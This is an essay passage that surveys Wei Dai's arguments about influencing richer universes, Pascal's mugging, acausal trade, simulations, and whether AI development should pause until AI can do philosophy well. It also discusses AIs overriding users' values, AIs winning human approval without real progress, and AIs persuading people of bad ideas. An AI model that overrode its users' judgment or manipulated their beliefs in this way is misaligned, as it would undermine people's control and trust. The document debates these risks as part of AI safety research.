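Another commenter thought that Dai's ratio came from a mistake in averaging. Suppose someone gives 10 per cent to a view on which the two universes are equally valuable and 90 per cent to a view on which the richer one is worth 1,000 times as much. If our universe is the unit, the richer one is worth 900.1 on average. If the richer one is the unit, ours is worth 0.1009 on average, so the richer one is worth only about ten times as much. The averages alone give no reason to prefer either unit. Dai preferred to keep the views separate, as delegates. He guessed that more than 80 per cent of his delegates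 who care about astronomical waste would value a universe with 10^(10^120) operations at least 100 times as much as one with 10^120. The commenter would have said 50 or 60 per cent. These guesses are fairly close, and the two disagree more about how to combine the views.

### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger says he will use powers from outside our world to save a vast number of lives if you give him $5. However unlikely his story is, he can name a number so large that paying seems to have the higher expected value. Dai is unsure whether his own argument has the same fault. He thinks the analogy is loose, because he is only asking us to get into a position where we can work out the right thing to do, not to pay.

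Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to find an otherwise sensible rule for refusing the mugger. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent. The man dies that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had a probability below 1 in 10^21 of working.

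Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff is sometimes not worth a tiny loss of probability. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

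A cap on value makes a theory timid, and the world's distance from the cap depends on events nobody here can influence. Under such a theory, if enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value. A cap on the total across all universes would make this worse, because the rest of the multiverse might already have brought the total close to the limit. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this argument from remote regions and a related one by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. Fanaticism is roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends an argument of this kind against Russell's objections. The reference to Egyptology comes from population ethics, where it seems absurd for the value of having a child today to depend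 on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

Recklessness also has the drawback that, given very weak further assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are very confident, but not certain, that infinite value is impossible, and who have to divide a vast stock of resources between building an excellent finite civilisation and looking for infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably devote nearly everything to the search, and would continue until they were completely certain it would fail.

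This weakens Dai's reply about the mugger. He asks only for a chance to find out what is right, but a reckless agent could use up the whole universe doing so. His plan therefore needs a rule for when to stop searching, but he says only that the search would take "some fraction" of our universe's resources.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) offers a way to compare infinite prospects without capping value. If eternity in heaven is worth kω, where ω is an infinite number, a chance p of it is worth pkω, so halving the chance halves the value. The St Petersburg gamble has a much smaller value, though still an infinite one. An agent could use these values to choose between two searches for infinite value, but they give no reason to stop searching, because pkω is still larger than any finite number.

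Giving the reckless view a low probability does not necessarily help either. Beckstead and Thomas show that if a person handles moral uncertainty by expected utility, and prefers an option whenever some of her moral views favour it and none opposes it, her overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of those views. If one of them has no upper limit, the sum has none either, however small that view's weight. Dai avoids this result by addressing only the utilitarian part of a person and assuming that each moral view's influence is normalised separately, so that enormous stakes under one view are not enough for it to override the others. His argument therefore does not address how much of her effort should go to the utilitarian part.

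Others have tried to refuse the mugger by examining the probabilities more closely. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" response, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that a different god might punish the belief the first one rewards. The same doubt applies to trying to leave a simulation. Some simulators might welcome the attempt and others might end the simulation because of it, and nobody knows which are more common.

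### Short-lived simulations

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that we should assume a low correlation between situations in which many people would be hurt and what any random person claims they can affect. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Tomasik reaches a similar result by counting copies. He argues that in a universe large enough for a mugger to control N people, the number of people who instead meet liars or pranksters, or who are hallucinating, should be proportional to N. The chance that someone really can save N people is then about k/N for some constant k, so the expected value of paying stays finite however large N gets.

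Tomasik applies this reasoning to people who hope to influence the next billions of years. Most of their copies may live in simulations that end soon, because simulators can run many short histories with the computing power that one long history needs. Efforts to shape the far future achieve nothing in a simulation that stops next year, but relieving someone's pain today does good in every copy's world. If influencing the far future looks 10^30 times as important as helping someone now, but 10^20 short simulations repeat the help, the advantage falls to a factor of 10^10. In Tomasik's own rough calculation, influencing the far future is still more important by several orders of magnitude.

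Dai's plan could also fail if simulations are short. He relies on rich universes running copies of our history, but if those copies stop early, the superintelligence that is supposed to find the way out never appears in them. His other routes are less vulnerable to this problem, since an oracle or a careful reasoner could learn what such a superintelligence would decide without running the whole history.

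### Whether anyone should act on it now

Someone who accepts all three premises may still have no idea what to do about them. Beckstead and Thomas call this problem cluelessness. It often seems impossible to tell how an action changes the chance of an infinite payoff, and to a reckless agent hardly anything matters except that chance. One answer is that a flourishing civilisation is best placed to discover infinite value, if any exists. A reader of the copy of *Beyond Astronomical Waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum gave this answer, agreeing that most expected value probably lies outside our finite universe but considering the practical implications minor: keeping humanity alive, spreading utilitarian values and building safe AI. Dai puts more emphasis on philosophical competence, because he thinks people could do well with this universe and still fail with the larger ones.

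Beckstead and Thomas point out that the reasons for acting would become strange even if the actions stayed the same. The main reason to prevent climate change might be to improve the odds that someone eventually finds infinite value, rather than to spare future generations harm.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that dismissing the whole subject as too weird, as some people prefer to do, is hard to reconcile with accepting Bostrom's case for the far future, which already follows expected value to unusual conclusions. He borrows Ajeya Cotra's image of a "train to crazy town" whose passengers disagree about where to get off. He thinks the track runs out in places, because existing theories break down there instead of just giving strange answers.

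In a later LessWrong review of the 2018 post, the reviewer agreed with Dai about competence but held that people with present-day brains shouldn't try to influence other universes on a large scale, and should leave that to "a literal galaxy brain" that could trust its own philosophy. This is close to Dai's plan, which leaves the search to a superintelligence. The reviewer did think, with low to moderate confidence, that people should consider now which of their copies they are choosing for.

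### Simulators as readers, and trade between universes

In 2010 Dai advised people to decide for all their copies at once, simulated or not, but thought they might reasonably act mostly as if only the unsimulated one existed. In a later note he writes that influence through his simulated copies now matters about as much to him as influence in base universes. He describes this as a change over the fifteen years since 2010, which dates the note to about 2025.

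He gives four reasons. There are probably universes with vastly greater computing resources than ours, so there are probably more simulations containing him than he had thought. Simulators may have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors, including curiosity about aliens, entertainment, altruism and collecting philosophical ideas. He has been lucky in ways that seem more likely if he is in a simulation. And civilisation is doing badly, in that it looks more likely than it did in 2010 that we will go through the transition to advanced AI without the main decision-makers paying attention to important philosophical questions.

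Dai's luck seems to be weak evidence for simulations, since some people will be lucky in any large world. The point about AI lowers the value of trying to influence a base universe, but it isn't evidence for simulations. When a reader asked how anyone could reason about which computationally powerful universes to include, Dai agreed that it was very difficult and called his view his best guess. In practice, the view mainly leads him to think and write with possible simulators as an additional audience. He hopes his ideas might interest or benefit some of them, even if people here largely ignore those ideas.

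*Universes can specialize*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, proposes a way to use our universe without having to escape it. It relies on acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other will do. Suppose our universe can produce 10 widgets or 100 diamonds, and another can produce 100 widgets or 10 diamonds. We want widgets and its inhabitants want diamonds. If each side makes what the other wants, there will be 100 of each, instead of the 10 of each there would be if both made what they wanted themselves. An advanced civilisation would simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants value, and would cooperate only with those who do the same. If this works, people would fill most of our universe with whatever it is comparatively good at producing, whether or not anyone here wants it.

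The post also suggests deals that would look good from behind a veil of ignorance, where no one yet knows their place in the multiverse. One deal, very similar to Tom's with Eve, gives a set of values more power in futures where the stakes are higher by its own standards. Two researchers commented on the main idea. Anthony DiGiovanni thought people working on acausal trade already knew and accepted it. Emery Cooper found specialisation plausible between universes with different physical laws, but also expected goods that partly satisfy many value systems to be important.

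A sceptical commenter objected that we can't change what other universes produce, so making diamonds only leaves us with fewer widgets. The post's author replied that a good predictor's forecast depends on how we decide, so our choice of how to decide also determines what the predictor expects and does. This is the reasoning behind UDT, and it will persuade only people who accept something like UDT.

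Another reader asked how she would benefit from things made in a universe she could never visit. The author answered that the case depends on caring about what happens there. In *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter doubted both that mathematical universes have an objective prior and that we should care about them at all. Dai is inclined to think that a probability measures how much a person cares about a world. If so, someone who gives those universes no weight isn't making a mistake and has no reason to trade with them.

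## 2018 to 2026: what the two problems imply for building AI

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai wants humanity to become able to answer the questions raised by trying to influence richer universes before anyone makes the attempt. This requires improving our collective philosophical competence, which is the ability to make progress on questions that experiment and proof do not settle, and to notice our errors about them. He reasons that one mistake about richer universes could forfeit most of the value at stake, and that we can't expect to see evidence of the mistake, as an engineer who miscalculates a load does when the bridge sags.

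The best opportunity Dai can foresee is the arrival of advanced AI, but AI could also end the inquiry early. If an AI acts on a vast scale according to one theory of probability or value, it may use up resources that people would have used differently under a better theory, and those who find the mistake later may be unable to reverse it.

### What Dai wants from an AI

Dai wants an AI's philosophical competence to scale with its other intellectual abilities. Otherwise people may become able to reshape galaxies without knowing any better than they do today what to do with them. Another LessWrong writer compares this to having the science and technology of 1960 with the philosophy of 1460.

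He also wants AIs to correct their users' philosophical errors rather than just defer to them. If a government told its AI to spend every available resource on a search for infinite value, a deferential AI would organise the search. Dai wants an AI that would first explain that the plan follows from a reckless theory with no rule for stopping.

If probabilities measure how much someone cares about each world, correcting her is harder, because caring only about the worlds where she wins the lottery is not a factual mistake. An AI that overrode her weights would be imposing its own values, but if it accepted all of them, it would also accept confusions she might reject after more thought. Dai's proposal needs a way to distinguish her values from her confusions.

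An AI should also be able to give up its starting assumptions, unlike the agent that can never believe in a halting oracle, however good the evidence. A fixed prior could do similar harm to AIs. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes on LessWrong, Dai wrote that solving AI welfare may require understanding consciousness well. A commenter replied that UDASSA already comes close to an answer. Under this approach, one chooses a natural way to encode experiences and another to encode physical systems. The shorter the program that leads from a system to an experience, the more of that experience the system has.

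Dai asked how an encoding could cover all possible experiences, how to tell the good ones from the bad, and what to do about the arbitrary choice of universal computer, which he thought could not be dismissed in this case. The commenter conceded that no data would correct an error in that choice, but said there was no better prior. If an AI's designers choose a computer that needs 20 more bits than another to get from a silicon chip to the experience of pain, the AI will give that pain about a millionth of the weight it would have on the other computer. Nothing the AI observes will show which weight is right.

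### Why he would pause first

Dai's plan A is to pause AI development and, during the pause, make people more intelligent and learn how philosophical reasoning works. He thinks the pause may have to last several decades, judging by how long philosophers have worked on metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. Plan B, or part of it, is to make AIs better at philosophy. He thinks someone will have to do this eventually, but would prefer to wait until people are much smarter on average and understand philosophy better.

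He doubts that AI will become good at philosophy by default. Developers train models on huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy and long-range strategy offer little of either. If development continues, he expects AI to speed up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people much more than it speeds up philosophy. It might even slow philosophy down, by producing plausible bad arguments or persuading people that their own bad ideas are good.

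Plan B could go wrong in several ways. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* pointed out that reasoning precisely, noticing confusion and turning it into useful questions are central to almost any intellectual task. Training an AI to do philosophy may therefore make it more powerful in general, which a pause is meant to prevent. Dai agreed that this was a major risk, and added that it may be impossible to improve AI philosophy much in the time available. He also said that making an AI look competent is much easier than making it competent, and would give people a false sense of security. People can measure progress in philosophy only by their own judgment, and it may be easier for an AI to win their approval than to make progress.

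Others would rather wait for AI to help. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expects the first aligned AIs to be assistants that accept correction and have no philosophical views they want to act on. People could use them to trace the implications of each position. Another thought a pause might be ten times as useful if it came once AI could help with the problems.

Dai replied that the tree of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially with each round of replies. Someone has to judge which branches deserve attention, and philosophers who have read the same literature already disagree about what it supports. Under time pressure, many people would let the AI decide. He also asked why there should be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent for later ones, and researchers could use it to make the next AIs more helpful with philosophy.

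Plan A also has critics. One commenter on *Wei Dai's Shortform* has thought since the early 1990s that no usefully long pause is feasible, and expects at most a "speed bump". Another doubted that even decades would be enough to solve some of the problems, since people have spent centuries on questions such as how to make an agent act in the interests of the person it serves. If the first commenter is right, the details of plan B matter more than Dai's ranking of the plans. Dai was asked what he would have AIs do with a billion dollars if no pause came. He said that good strategic advice might matter even more than good philosophy, because people are terrible at strategy too. He would first ask a strategically competent AI what he should be asking it, if he could trust the answer.

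### What a short wait would achieve

Dai's list of problems includes the "surprisingly low value" of short pauses compared with longer ones. In his view, a near-optimal future may require correct solutions to many problems, so solving one helps little while others remain open. He illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) and its fourth power. If x is the length of a pause in years, f can represent the chance of solving one problem, and f^4 the chance of solving four independent ones. The last column of the table extends the example to ten problems.

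| Length of pause | One problem | All of four | All of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 52% |

With one problem, the first decade helps most. With ten, the first decade adds less than 6 percentage points, the second about 21 and the third 26. Dai gives two further reasons why later years might be worth more. Each new generation of people with enhanced intelligence could speed up the work, and at some point humanity may understand enough to choose a sensible policy on AI. The numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. Short pauses look much better if solving nine of the ten problems secures most of the value.

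In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation for the leading AI companies. The law would make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and would also require risk assessments and outside testing. He opposes a general pause. In Dai's example, a 90-day pause raises the chance of solving one problem by 0.9 percentage points. The increase is 0.4 points for solving all of four problems and 0.02 points for solving all of ten.

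The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, because his wait gives testers time to find faults that tests can reveal, such as a model's willingness to help terrorists. A test could not reveal that a model has the wrong prior over universes. Repeated waits could add up, though it would take about forty 90-day waits to make ten years. Dai's point about precedent also supports them, since a company that has learned to stop for three months may find it easier to stop for longer.

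### Whether AI can learn philosophy

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (Lean community, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

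Philosophy has no equivalent of Lean for most of its questions. A computer could check Beckstead and Thomas's proof, but that would not settle whether to accept recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. The Riemann proof is some evidence that models can do philosophy, because mathematics and philosophy both require precise reasoning. It is weak evidence that models have the judgment needed to choose between premises.

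The blogger Matthew Adelstein makes the more hopeful case in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay published under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog. He grants that people generally cannot verify answers to philosophical questions, which makes it less clear how an AI could come to know them. He still sees reasons to expect AI to do good philosophy, but does not guarantee that it will.

Adelstein discussed possible methods with Fin Moorhouse on the podcast of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. One is to have AIs design the tests for later AIs, though Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate themselves repeatedly as well as this requires. Another is to train several AIs with different rules for forming beliefs and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be reassuring if the AIs had started from very different assumptions. But AIs that all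 began with the universal distribution would agree in giving no weight to halting oracles, and they might all be wrong. The two also discussed whether people could recognise superhuman philosophy.

Adelstein thinks that handing the most important decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. One argument for this is that the people who would otherwise decide are far from the best human philosophers. Dai has questioned how much handing over decisions would help if AIs give different people different answers, and wondered what the chatbot Grok will tell its owner, Elon Musk, about philosophy.

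Dai has also suggested that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because scientists have to wait for experimental results and philosophers and strategists seemingly don't. This is a reason for optimism that runs against his main worry, though he was unsure what followed from it. Without experimental results to check against, AIs could also go a long way in the wrong direction before anyone noticed.

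### Whether anyone would use a solution

A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argued that the companies building AI would refuse a complete solution to metaethics and metaphilosophy. The commenter thought an aligned AI would fail in the market because it would decline to put large numbers of people out of work or fill the internet with low-quality text. The commenter wanted to reduce the companies' power from outside, through social pressure on their employees, protests, lawsuits and open AI development. Another reader answered that the companies' leaders would certainly accept a solution to the risk of losing control of AI, because losing control would kill them too.

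Dai shared the worry that companies would ignore a solution, but thought that spreading out power over AI would make almost every item on his list worse. He doubted that the average person was more likely than a company leader to care about metaethics, or easier to persuade. He added that if market pressure is the problem, many small developers would still have to compete, so the remedy is to override markets through international agreements and regulation. The commenter replied that the race comes from the chance of gaining huge power, which would drive countries as well as companies, and that spreading power more widely would make competition milder and give people some room to do the right thing.

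In his reply, Dai identifies a real gap, since decentralisation does not by itself make anyone interested in philosophy. But the commenter has a point about persuasion, because many founders of AI companies and early investors in them started out worried about safety, and the companies are racing anyway.

Another reader thought that esoteric problems, such as the one about richer universes in "Beyond Astronomical Waste", don't need to be solved before someone builds an aligned AI. The reader also thought that the longer a problem goes without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. This is persuasive if the AI keeps such questions open and answers them well. Dai worries that an AI could be obedient and well-meaning and still do neither.

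Another critic thought that politics and philosophy together could secure 80 or 90 per cent of the future's value much more easily than all of it, and that Dai had framed his problems too broadly to solve. But if richer universes could be worth far more than ours, 90 per cent of our universe's value may be a very small part of the total.

A reader asked Dai who had made progress on his problems outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on AI risk. Dai could not think of much. He mentioned work on decision theory and acausal trade at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, but wasn't sure how much of it was progress. He preferred to judge his efforts by how many decision-makers now understand the problems. He saw his limited reach beyond LessWrong as the main weakness by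 that measure, and considered having a language model turn his posts into a book.

Dai would like more philosophers to explain these problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public before trying to solve them. Six years after publishing a list of problems for philosophers, he knew of no concrete follow-up. One person replied that people in the field had little desire for such work, and that developers probably wouldn't use it unless its author also worked hard to meet and persuade the right people.

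Dai knew of only one professional philosopher at a company trying to build aligned general AI, Amanda Askell at Anthropic, and he compared such companies to one trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. Yet when Carlsmith, another philosopher, decided to join Anthropic to work on alignment, Dai felt bad without knowing why. He concluded that he had really wanted philosophers to work on the problems that company leaders cannot yet see.

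Moorhouse interviewed Dai for a Forethought episode released in June 2026. They discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions. The person who asked Dai about the billion dollars was considering starting a grantmaking programme for work on metaphilosophy.
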